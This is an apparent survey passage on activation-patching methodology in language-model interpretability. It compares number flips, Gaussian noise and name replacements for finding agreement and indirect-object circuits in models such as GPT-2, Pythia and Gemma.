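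This influence was important in an older type of model, the LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to read the subject's number from an LSTM's internal state. When the LSTM later chose the right verb, an attractor only slightly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. When it chose the wrong verb, their accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. Their accuracy was already lower at the subject in those sentences, so the attractor was not the only cause. Giulianelli and colleagues use "attractor" only for nouns whose number differs from the subject's, and call nouns with the same number helpful. By their definition, changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" turns an attractor into a helpful noun.

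Flipping the number of both nouns reverses the correct verb but keeps the mismatch between the nouns. In the invented model, this lowers the logit difference by 4, compared with 6 when only the subject is flipped, because the attractor now favours the verb that is correct for the clean prompt. A component that carries both nouns' numbers could therefore look weaker than it does when only the subject changes. Patching a component that only detects a mismatch should have no effect.

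As with names, comparing several flips can separate signals that a single flip leaves mixed. A component that carries only the subject's number should respond to flipping the subject, alone or together with the attractor, but not to flipping the attractor alone. A component that carries only the attractor's number should respond whenever the attractor is flipped. A component that detects a mismatch between the two numbers should respond to either single flip but not to flipping both.

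Replacing "key" with "door" changes the noun's meaning but not its number. Patching components that carry only number should have almost no effect, while patching those that process the particular noun may have some. The choice between "is" and "are" should barely change, so this edit is useful as a control rather than as a way to find the agreement circuit.

### Nouns and verbs that fit in one token

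Like other token replacements, a number flip must keep the number of tokens in the prompt the same, so it fails when the tokenizer encodes a singular noun as one token but splits its plural into a stem and an ending. Gaussian noise avoids this problem because it needs no second noun.

Each verb form should also be a single token, because the measure compares the probabilities of two next tokens. Mueller, Xia and Linzen note that left-to-right models tend to favour sequences with fewer tokens, so a comparison between a one-token form and a two-token form would be biased towards the one-token form.

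Researchers usually solve both problems by discarding words. Yao and colleagues kept 16 subject nouns, such as "guard", "doctor" and "farmer", whose singular and plural are each one token in Pythia. They scored the verb pairs "is"/"are", "was"/"were" and "has"/"have".

In other languages the filter removes much more. Mueller, Xia and Linzen translated the English sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and aimed for up to 200 prompts per structure. They had to leave out the model XLM-R because its tokenizer split too many of the nouns and verbs. For the remaining models, sometimes few of the original sentences passed the filter, so they wrote a second set with shorter, more common words such as "cats" and "see". The two sets gave consistent results, but both contain only words common enough to have their own token, so the results don't show how the models handle rare nouns. A 2026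 replication of agreement circuits compares bands of word frequency.

Flipping the number does not work for some nouns. "Sheep" is the same in the singular and plural, so "The sheep" would be both the clean and the corrupted prompt. "Scissors" has no ordinary singular, and "furniture" has no ordinary plural. Other nouns change meaning when flipped, as with "custom" and "customs".

Natural sentences have this problem more often than templates. Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences from Wikipedia articles and flipped each subject by hand. Some of the results are awkward, such as "The numbers of pilots" (from "The number of pilots") and "The affair of the CWGC" (from "The affairs of the CWGC"). The average logit difference in favour of the right verb was 4.29 on the original sentences and 3.75 on the altered ones. Half of the originals had singular subjects and half plural, so a general preference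 for singular or plural verbs would not explain the gap. It may arise because the altered sentences are less natural.

### Determiners that also carry number

"The" is the same before singular and plural nouns, so "the key" and "the keys" differ in one token. Many other determiners must change with the noun. For example, Zhang and colleagues change "These students who loved the Borgias" to "This student who loved the Borgias" in one of their three agreement datasets, which they base on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

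The two prompts are still the same length, but the number information now starts one word earlier and appears at two positions. If a researcher patches only the embedding of "student" into the plural prompt, the model receives the equivalent of "These student", with one plural cue and one singular cue.

If later components can use either cue, the two positions will be redundant, and noising them one at a time may fail to show that either matters. Patching each position separately and then both together would show how much the cues overlap.

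Nouns with the same singular and plural form are useful because the determiner alone can mark their number, as in "this sheep" and "these sheep". Comparing such pairs with pairs like "the student" and "the students", which differ only in the noun, would show whether the model uses the same components to get number from a determiner as from a plural ending.

When the subject has an indefinite article, the natural flip changes the prompt's length, because "a key" becomes "keys". In French and Spanish, the definite article also changes with number ("le" and "les", "el" and "los"), so an English pair that begins with "the" and differs in one word usually differs in two once translated.

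### Number flips in multilingual models

Mueller, Xia and Linzen applied the number flip to multilingual BERT, the left-to-right multilingual model XGLM, and monolingual models. In every language, the pattern of effects across layers depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb. The 30 most important neurons overlapped between languages more than expected by chance in XGLM, but mostly not in multilingual BERT.

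They also found that for several structures, the total effect in multilingual BERT was close to zero, although patching a selected set of its neurons produced effects in the hundreds. Many other neurons had weak effects in the opposite direction, which cancelled the strong ones. A flip that barely changes a model's answer can therefore still reveal components that carry the subject's number.

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) used denoising with English and Spanish pairs in Gemma 2B, an open Google model. They chose it partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens keeps more Spanish words whole, and they removed words that the tokenizer still split. In both languages, head 13.7 had the largest positive effect at the last position. It writes the subject's number along a single direction in the residual stream, and neurons in later MLPs read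 it and promote the matching verb form.

Adding the English direction to the head's output made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. This adds to the patching evidence by showing that a single vector obtained from English sentences controlled verb number in Spanish ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found heads with similar roles in Gemma 7B (head 22.6) and Gemma 2 2B (head 19.3).

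*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. It changed either the person or the number of a subject pronoun, instead of changing a noun. Each prompt contains a verb's infinitive and a request for its present tense, and ends with a pronoun such as "he" or "they". Where the verb changes with the pronoun, the paper kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token.

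In some languages the verb doesn't change with the subject. Swedish uses "talar" ("speak") after every pronoun, so both prompts have the same right answer and the logit difference between the two verb forms is always zero. For comparisons with these languages, Gidi and colleagues measured how much a patch raised the logit of the right form. This detects any effect of the pronoun on the model's confidence, even without agreement.

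Two languages with verb endings had more similar patterns of important heads than a language with endings and one without. English became more similar to the languages with endings in the third person singular, where its verbs have one. Gidi and colleagues caution that the heads they found may not all have the same role in ordinary sentences, because the prompts explicitly ask for a conjugation.

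### What a flip reveals between the subject and verb

A number flip changes one word, but activations at later words can also differ because attention heads copy information from the subject to them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that when a relative clause follows the subject, the word "that" and the verb after it receive information about the subject in the middle layers.

Yao and colleagues measured a similar effect in Pythia-1b. The main head that carries number to the last position, also head 13.7, takes it from both the subject and the preposition. By the end of training, patching only the head's connection from the preposition had about half the effect of patching its connection from the subject, and patching its connection from the second "the" had almost no effect. Flipping the subject's number can therefore show which intervening words store it, even though those words are the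 same in both prompts.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes agreement in terms of features instead of heads. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Some features detect the subject's number, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share over 85% of their features, including many that detect relative clauses and prepositions.

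Flipping the subject's number doesn't change the clause or phrase, so any of these features that matter in such a test must also vary with the subject's number, perhaps because earlier heads have copied that number onto the clause or phrase.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reused these sentence types to test a faster way to estimate the effect of patching. In its examples, the score is the probability of the wrong verb form minus that of the right one, such as "likes" minus "like" after "The athlete that the managers". A rise in the score means worse agreement, as with Finlayson and colleagues' ratio, so its sign is the opposite of an ordinary logit difference's.

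Yao and colleagues then used a variant of this method to look for neurons in Pythia-1b. They narrowed the mechanism to 18 neurons and head 13.7. Swapping this circuit's activations between singular and plural prompts produced 83% of the change caused by flipping the subject's number. The neurons at the subject's position respond strongly to plural nouns, but no more to singular nouns than to words that aren't nouns. Setting them to zero on a singular prompt might therefore do little, because they are already close to off, while patching from the plural prompt turns them on and favours the wrong verb.

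The circuit also transferred to sentences with relative clauses and to the Wikipedia sentences, but failed when an adverb came just before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", the flip and the choice of verb form are the same, but the model predicts the verb from an adverb instead of a noun.

### Comparisons between corruptions

None of these studies compares the agreement circuits found in one model with different kinds of corrupted prompt. It therefore remains an open question whether flipping a noun alone finds the same components as flipping a noun and its determiner, or whether flipping an attractor finds others.

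Zhang and colleagues come close to comparing the two kinds of subject flip, because their three datasets include both. They report that the model processes all three datasets similarly. But they measured this similarity using gradients on only the clean prompts, so it doesn't show that the two flips would give the same circuit. The datasets also differ in sentence structure and in which verbs are scored.

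Mueller, Xia and Linzen compared the number flip with a control that swapped words between common English phrases such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". The most important neurons for the two edits hardly overlapped, even though adjacent subjects and verbs are often common word pairs too. This makes it less likely that the neurons found with the flip are just neurons for familiar word combinations, but the control is a different task, not another corruption of the agreement task.

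Yao and colleagues provide the most direct numerical comparison between substituting a flipped activation and substituting an average one. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, Pythia-1b's average logit difference was 3.48 for the clean prompts and −3.48 for the flipped ones. Replacing the output of head 13.7 with its average over singular and plural prompts lowered the difference to 1.15, 67% of the way to zero. Replacing it with the output from the flipped prompt lowered the difference to −1.25, 68% of the way to −3.48. For this head, removing the number information and reversing it had almost the same scaled effect. Yao and colleagues ranked heads by the smaller of these two scores, so we can't tell from their lists whether each replacement alone would have ranked the weaker heads in the same order.

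## Gaussian noise in place of a rewritten prompt

Gaussian noise corruption keeps the original prompt and adds random numbers to the embeddings of its key tokens, which obscures what those tokens were. Unlike name swaps, 01 years and number flips, it doesn't need a second word that fits the same place in the prompt. The main worry is that the model may stop working normally when it receives the resulting vectors, because they correspond to no word.

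### How to add the noise

Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, added noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name before GPT-2 XL's first layer. They drew the noise for each number in these embeddings independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in a sample of text. They then used denoising as usual, restoring one clean activation at a time in the noisy run.

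The effect of the noise may vary from draw to draw, so each prompt was tested with ten draws. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the original embedding survives. Suppose that the numbers in an embedding average about zero. Noise with k times their standard deviation is then a vector about k times as long as the embedding, in an unrelated direction. The cosine similarity between the original and noisy embeddings, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, is about:

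1 / √(1 + k²)

With k = 3 the similarity is 0.32, so little of the original token remains. With k = 1 it is 0.71, and Meng and colleagues found this noise too weak because the probability of the right answer hardly fell, leaving little for a restored activation to recover. They also tried uniform noise between −3 and 3 standard deviations, for which k is about 1.7 and the similarity 0.5. This reduced the probability enough for tracing, though by less than the standard noise. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings gave a similar result.

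Researchers have to set the amount of noise separately for each model because embedding scales vary. Meng and colleagues used 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX, two larger open models. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, adjusts the noise until the cosine similarity is about 0.5. If the formula above holds for those models, that corresponds to about 1.7 standard deviations.

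### Advantages and costs

With Gaussian noise, researchers don't have to write a matching prompt for each original. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements this way. Zhang and Nanda tested token replacement on the same kind of prompt, which required pairs with the same number of tokens and different answers. Their dataset has 145 pairs.

Using noise instead of a rewritten prompt saves the most work when the key information is long or isn't text. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how models judge sources, and adds noise to a whole passage that presents an analyst's claim, using the original recipe of three standard deviations and ten draws. Writing a replacement that matched the passage token by token would be much harder.

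Image tokens have no obvious counterparts either. *Where Hallucinations Live* compares noise with three other ways to corrupt them. Deleting the tokens reproduced the early peak in importance found with noise. Shuffling them did not, and blurring the image failed in a model whose image tokenizer is robust to blur.

One drawback of noise is that the noisy prompt has no right answer of its own to use as the wrong answer in the logit difference. If "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower", the wrong answer is "Rome", but adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" suggests no particular city. Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer from the replacement prompt, which is possible only if there is such a prompt. This matters less for indirect object identification, where the subject's name is an obvious wrong answer, and for subject-verb agreement, where the other verb form is an obvious one.

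The noise may also fail to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda gave this in 2024 as a main reason researchers had largely stopped using the method. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the noise changed the answer so little in some conditions that the denominator of the recovery score was close to zero, so the study capped its most extreme scores.

Noise also gives the researcher less control over what changes. Replacing S2 with the indirect object's name changes the name but leaves a name in that position. Noise obscures that the token was "John", that it was a name, and that it was a word at all, so patching components that respond to any of these facts may have an effect.

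### Noise on the repeated name

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a name swap on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They corrupted only S2, either by replacing it with the indirect object's name or by adding noise of the usual three standard deviations. They restored the output of one head at a time, at all positions, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. Positive heads move the output back towards the clean answer, and negative heads move it further away.

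| Metric | Detected with both | Name swap only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7 and 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6; negative: 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 3.0; negative: 0.10 and 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6; negative: 10.7 and 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | negative: 0.10 |

Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues published. When the metric is the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend, the two corruptions give matching results for seven heads and differ only on head 3.0. The results match for four of nine heads when the metric is probability and for five of eight when it is KL divergence. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the metric as well as the corruption.

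Head 3.0 is a duplicate token head. After a name swap, S2 still repeats an earlier name, so the other duplicate token and induction heads continue to signal a repetition, now of the wrong name, and may counteract the restored head. Noise leaves them no repeated name to signal, which could make head 3.0 easier to detect. The difference may also be small, because a fixed cut-off can separate two heads that have similar effects.

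The probability metric misses head 11.10 under the name swap because the swap lowers the indirect object's average probability from 0.48 to 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than another 0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, short of the −0.027 cut-off for a negative head. Noise lowers the probability only to 0.13, which leaves much more room for a negative effect. The metric therefore detects the head under noise for a reason unrelated to noise disrupting the model.

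Head 0.10, another duplicate token head, is harder to explain. It normally helps with the task, but restoring its clean output under noise made the answer worse on all three metrics, although the effect on logit difference was too small to count as a detection. The name swap produced no such effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. They suggest that noise affects early heads most because these heads receive the noisy embedding almost directly.

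This explains why the head's output is wrong in the noisy run, but not why replacing it with the correct output does harm. The harm must arise in later components, which receive head 0.10's clean output together with a noisy embedding at the same position. They may respond differently to that combination than to a real name.

Neither corruption of S2 detects the name movers 9.6 and 10.0, which appear when a researcher corrupts the first two names instead.

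### Signs that noise disrupts the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Their main evidence is the attention of the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. After the name swap, they behaved the same way, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to S1.

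Zhang and Nanda then tried to repair the corrupted runs by restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads. This recovered 104% of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs after a name swap, but only 49% after noise. The name movers' attention also returned nearly to normal after the swap but not after noise. They speculate that noise also lets other corrupted information reach the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads cannot correct.

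Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and there is a simpler explanation for part of it. The swap changes which name is repeated, whereas noise removes the information about repetition. If neither name were repeated, nothing in the prompt would favor either one, so even a model working normally might well divide its attention between them. An ABC prompt that replaces only S2, such as "John and Mary … Carol", also removes the repetition but consists of ordinary words. If the name movers divide their attention in the same way on that prompt, the weights of 0.26 and 0.21 are not evidence of disruption. Zhang and Nanda don't report this comparison.

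The recovery scores also use different scales. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 after the swap and 0 after noise. Recovering 0.49 of the gap under noise gives a logit difference of about 1.7, which would score (1.7 + 3.5)/7 = 0.74 on the name swap's scale. The change of scale would therefore account for a little under half of the difference between the scores of 0.49 and 1.04.

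Changes in the S-inhibition heads' attention may explain some of the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the keys these heads use at S2 depend partly on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Without a repetition, the S-inhibition heads may attend less to S2, so restoring the values there would pass on less of the clean signal. An ABC prompt also lacks the repetition and could have the same effect. The wrong sign of head 0.10 is clearer evidence that noise disrupts the model, because removing the repetition does not obviously explain it.

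### Noise on the start year

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on greater-than with 300 prompts. They either replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01 or added noise to that token's embedding, and again restored one head at a time. The table lists the positive heads.

| Metric | 01 prompts | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
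| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 | 7.10, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 9.1 |

The 01 prompts gave only one negative head, 10.7, with KL divergence. Noise gave negative heads 6.1, 8.6 and 9.5 with the logit difference, and 5.9 and 7.6 with the metrics based on probability. Whether head 6.1 is negative or positive under noise therefore depends on the metric.

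Zhang and Nanda write that the heads found with noise have little in common with those from 01 prompts, except for 7.10 and 9.1. These are the only two heads that both methods detect with every metric, though both also detect 10.4 with logit difference and 6.9 with KL divergence. Zhang and Nanda describe the noise results as extremely noisy and out of line with earlier findings, while the plots for 01 prompts are easy to interpret.

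Their lists only partly support this. The circuit that Hanna and colleagues published with 01 prompts has seven heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. Noise detects five of them with probability or KL divergence, whereas the 01 prompts never detect more than four. Noise also detects 6.1, which is in the poster version of Hanna and colleagues' circuit. The description fits the logit difference better, where noise detects only two of the seven heads and adds several that the published circuit lacks.

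The way Zhang and Nanda calculated the logit difference may contribute to this. They add up the logits of all years after the start year and subtract the logits of all years before it. The two groups usually differ in size. For a start year of 41 there are 58 later years and 41 earlier ones, and for 90 there are 9 and 90. A head that raises the logit of every year by 0.1 would change the score by 1.7 in the first case and by −8.1 in the second, without favouring later years over earlier ones. In the indirect-object task, an equal boost to both names cancels out. Changing 41 to 01 leaves a number in place, so heads that boost all years may hardly change, while noise could affect them more.

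Noise avoids the unusual leading-zero token in 01 prompts, but it doesn't solve the problem of early start years. A model that cannot read the start year has to predict typical end years, and nearly all of these are valid when the war began in 02, so the corruption still has little effect on such prompts.

Other settings can change a greater-than circuit at least as much as the corruption does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applied one discovery method to a Llama model, varying how the method combines results from different prompts and what it uses as replacement activations. With one pair of settings, less than 9% of the connections found in either the resulting circuit or the median circuit appeared in both.

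### Factual recall, arithmetic and code

Noise can give clearer results than token replacement. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' results, but token replacement gave a much weaker one. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. When they restored only one layer at a time, neither corruption gave a strong peak in the middle layers.

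Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J on sums such as "X + Y =" after two worked examples, and either added noise to both numbers or replaced them with other random numbers. For addition and subtraction, replacement concentrated the effect in fewer MLP layers, with peaks up to four times as high. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same results. They conclude that patching can depend rather unpredictably on the corruption.

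A third test used a small attention-only model that completes the documentation of Python functions. When effects were measured by logit difference, noise produced a longer and less orderly list of heads than replacement did. Both corruptions still detected heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position with every metric. An earlier study had found that these two heads, which are unrelated to GPT-2 small's head 3.0, directly supply the answer. The strongest components may therefore be detected with either corruption, even when detection of weaker ones depends on which is used.

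Zhang and Nanda think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they don't claim that noise results are illusory or overly inflated. They recommend using token replacement whenever possible and keeping noise for cases where there is no similar word or no way to match the tokens.

### A partial test on subject-verb agreement

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied noise to subject-verb agreement to find out whether models process grammar and facts in different places. They used the same settings as Meng and colleagues on sentences from BLiMP. With facts, MLPs matter most in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, and attention matters most in later layers at the last word. This division was less apparent for agreement, where MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 30 to 35 and attention peaked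 earlier, around layer 25.

Niu and colleagues reported effects by layer instead of by head and did not run a number flip for comparison, so their results can't show whether noise would identify the same agreement heads as a flip. No published study seems to make this comparison on the same model and sentences.

Gaussian noise and a rewritten prompt would probably not be interchangeable. Noise on "key" in "The key to the cabinets" removes the subject's number but leaves the plural attractor. In the invented model used earlier, a singular subject adds 3 to the logit difference between "is" and "are", and a plural attractor subtracts 1, so the clean prompt gives 2. Flipping the subject gives −4, and noise that completely hides the subject's number gives −1. The noisy prompt therefore favors "are", because only the attractor's contribution remains. Noise would also hide that "key" is a noun,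 so it could affect components that identify the subject as well as those that carry its number.

### Newer work on off-distribution activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining parts of two normal activations can produce an abnormal one, just as noise can. Suppose that the normal values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Patching individual neurons from a well-formed corrupted prompt can therefore also put the model off distribution.

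Grant and colleagues consider a shift harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, and harmful if it activates a route that normal inputs never use. They construct a small network that gives a positive score to inputs of class A and a score of zero to inputs of class B. Shifting a class B activation by the average difference between the classes makes its score positive, as intended. But in one of their two cases, the whole score comes from a unit that is inactive for every normal input of either class. Someone who saw only the output might think the intervention had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

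Restoring an activation in a noisy run could mislead in the same way, but Grant and colleagues give no direct evidence that it does. They cite Zhang and Nanda's attention results as an indirect sign of off-distribution activations. They measure such activations for three other methods, but don't test Gaussian noise or any of the three tasks.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check based on this work. The check measures how far each patched activation is from those in clean runs and flags any activation whose distance exceeds 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmful if patching it has a large effect. The library's description says that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious. Grant and colleagues don't show this in their main text, where their constructed network proves only that such effects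 are possible.

The check would also miss the problem with noise. In denoising, the patched activation comes from a clean run, so it is normal. The noisy run produces the abnormal activations around it, and a useful check would have to measure those.

Some researchers avoid noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies models that infer mathematical formulas from data, cites Zhang and Nanda's warning and uses averages and replaced tokens instead.

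*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It studies an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a particular Latin phrase, and corrupts the phrase with either noise or random common English words such as "the" and "of". Both corruptions remove the phrase without substituting a meaningful alternative, so this comparison avoids the main difficulty with comparing noise and a name swap. Unlike in the original recipe, the noise replaces the embeddings instead of being added to them, and its scale is one standard deviation instead of three.

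With noise, the model produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, including repeated characters and fragments of code. Kulumba and colleagues then restored the clean activation at the last position, one layer at a time, on 30 prompts with five random draws each. At layer 3, this recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words. They explain that heads in the next few layers still need to read from the phrase's positions, and cannot use the noisy activations there. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two corruptions were within about 3 percentage points of each other.

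## Which names are corrupted and which heads are found

An indirect-object prompt contains three names, and a researcher can corrupt any of them. Zhang and Nanda ran the same denoising experiment on GPT-2 small with different names replaced. They found only one head that helps with the task, 9.9, both when they replaced the last name and when they replaced the first two.

### Replacing the last name or the first two

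The clean prompt is again "John and Mary … John", with "Mary" as the right answer. The table shows the three corruptions.

| Names replaced | Corrupted prompt | Contains "Mary"? | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, by the indirect object's name | John and Mary … Mary | yes | Mary |
| S1 and IO, by random names | Alice and Bob … John | no | none |
| All three, by random names | Alice and Bob … Carol | no | none |

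With S2 replaced, as in the comparison with noise, every metric detected the same five heads that help: induction head 5.5, S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and name mover 9.9. With S1 and IO replaced, the results were:

| Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | 9.9 | none |
| KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

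The logit difference now detects all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition or induction heads. When S1 and IO are corrupted with noise instead of replaced, every metric detects the same three name movers, and again none detects an S-inhibition head. With logit difference as the metric, the two replacement experiments together detect nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit.

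Zhang and Nanda suggest that replacing S2 traces information about which name is the indirect object or where it appears, while replacing S1 and IO traces where the model processes the names themselves. When a prompt has several important tokens, they recommend corrupting different ones in turn.

When all three names were replaced, the average probability of "Mary" in the corrupted prompt was 0.0005, too low for the probability metric to detect either negative name mover. The logit difference still detected both.

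A rough calculation shows how much the probability metric distorts the comparison between heads. In a separate experiment with ABC prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that restoring head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.6, while restoring head 10.7 lowered it by 1.6. If these changes came entirely from the logit of "Mary", restoring head 9.9 would multiply its probability by about 13, from 0.0005 to 0.0066, and restoring head 10.7 would divide it by about 5, to 0.0001. The increase is about 15 times the decrease, although the logit effects are of similar size. Restoring head 9.6, which has a logit effect of 1.1, would add only 0.001. This distortion may also explain why only head 9.9 was detected with the probability metric when S1 and IO were replaced.

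### Why a missing name hides the S-inhibition heads

S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers avoid, and the name movers copy one of the others. A researcher could restore an S-inhibition head's clean output in each corrupted run.

In "John and Mary … Mary", the corrupted S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "Mary". The restored head steers them away from "John" instead. Because the prompt contains "Mary", the name movers can attend more to that name and copy it, which raises the logit difference.

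In "Alice and Bob … John", the restored head can still shift the name movers' attention away from the first slot, but, as with ABC prompts, no shift of attention can produce "Mary".

Restoring a name mover, by contrast, directly supplies "Mary", and restoring a negative name mover directly lowers the logit for "Mary". This is why replacing S1 and IO singles out the heads that write names to the output.

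It also suggests why replacing S2 misses name movers 9.6 and 10.0. Restoring one name mover corrects only that head's output, while restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect all three name movers.

Restored information can fail to show up in the patching result. For example, restoring the previous token head 4.11 in "Alice and Bob … John" puts back the information that "John" came just before "and". The induction heads could match this with the later "John" and signal that the repeated name was in the first slot. The S-inhibition heads could pass that signal on, but the name movers would still have only "Alice", "Bob" and "John" to copy.

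The logit difference between "Bob" and "Alice" might show this activity. If the restored signal makes the name movers attend less to the first slot, the logit for "Bob" should rise relative to the logit for "Alice".

Zhang and Nanda's two main corruptions differ in two ways, since replacing S1 and IO removes both "Mary" and the repeated name. Two other prompts would make these changes one at a time. "John and Mary … Carol" keeps "Mary" but has no repeated name, so restoring the S-inhibition heads should help. Restoring them should not help much with "Alice and Bob … Bob", which has a repeated name but lacks "Mary".

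### Small effects and the detection cut-off

A head missing from one of these lists may still have an effect. Zhang and Nanda use a cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean, calculated over all the heads, so a few very large effects raise the cut-off for every other head.

We can estimate this cut-off for prompts with all three names replaced from the average effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues published for the 26 circuit heads. If the other 118 heads have effects close to zero, the cut-off for denoising is about 0.6 above the mean. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are above it, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 are below the negative cut-off. Zhang and Nanda found exactly these five heads by replacing S1 and IO.

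Three of the four S-inhibition heads fall below the cut-off but have effects clearly above zero. The smallest of these effects, 0.13 for head 7.3, is several times its margin of error. The fourth, head 8.6, has no measurable effect.

### AND and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda contrast denoising with noising using two toy cases, an AND circuit and an OR circuit. Their description of noising in the OR circuit says "denoising" in two places where the argument requires "noising". The results are easy to derive from scratch.

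Let A and B be 1 when they carry the right signal and 0 when they are corrupted, and let C be the output. In the AND circuit, C is 1 only if both inputs are 1, while in the OR circuit one is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which the inputs add up, so here each input that is 1 adds 0.5 to C.

| Circuit | Denoise A: rise in C | Noise A: fall in C | Noise A and B: fall in C |
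|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Denoising A starts with both inputs at 0, and noising A starts with both at 1. The results for B are the same. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* concludes that methods based on noising cannot fully recover OR circuits, and most methods for finding circuits use noising.

The S-inhibition heads and the name "Mary" form something like an AND circuit, because the name movers need both the heads' signal to avoid "John" and "Mary" in the prompt to produce the right answer.

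The choice of names to replace determines whether the AND circuit affects the denoising result. Replacing S2 corrupts A but leaves B at 1, so the circuit's output equals A and denoising the S-inhibition heads works. Replacing S1 and IO, or all three names, sets both inputs to 0, so denoising A alone achieves little.

This is one reason to follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to make small changes when exploring. They note that denoising usually has low sensitivity and that a narrower set of prompts increases it. A small change leaves more of the other inputs intact, so restoring a single component is more likely to recover the original behavior.

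### Why noising with ABC prompts found them

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by noising with ABC prompts. The model ran on the clean prompt, so "Mary" was always available. In terms of the toy circuit, they started with A and B at 1 and set A to 0.

This result did not require path patching. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised whole heads with ABC prompts, the four S-inhibition heads ranked 1st, 3rd, 4th and 6th of 144. In the denoising ranking, they came 133rd, 8th, 7th and 10th.

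The next table compares the lists of heads from different corruptions and directions, all measured by logit difference. The last two rows come from applying the two-standard-deviation rule to Vaidvanathan and colleagues' averages, as above.

| Names replaced | Direction | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, by IO | denoising | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO | denoising | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
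| All three | denoising | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| All three | noising | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

In the last row, heads 3.0, 7.3 and 9.6 are too close to the cut-off to classify without the exact effects of the 118 other heads. Apart from these three and head 9.9, the row matches the first one. Noising with three new names and denoising with a replaced S2 both run the model on a prompt that contains "Mary" and "John".

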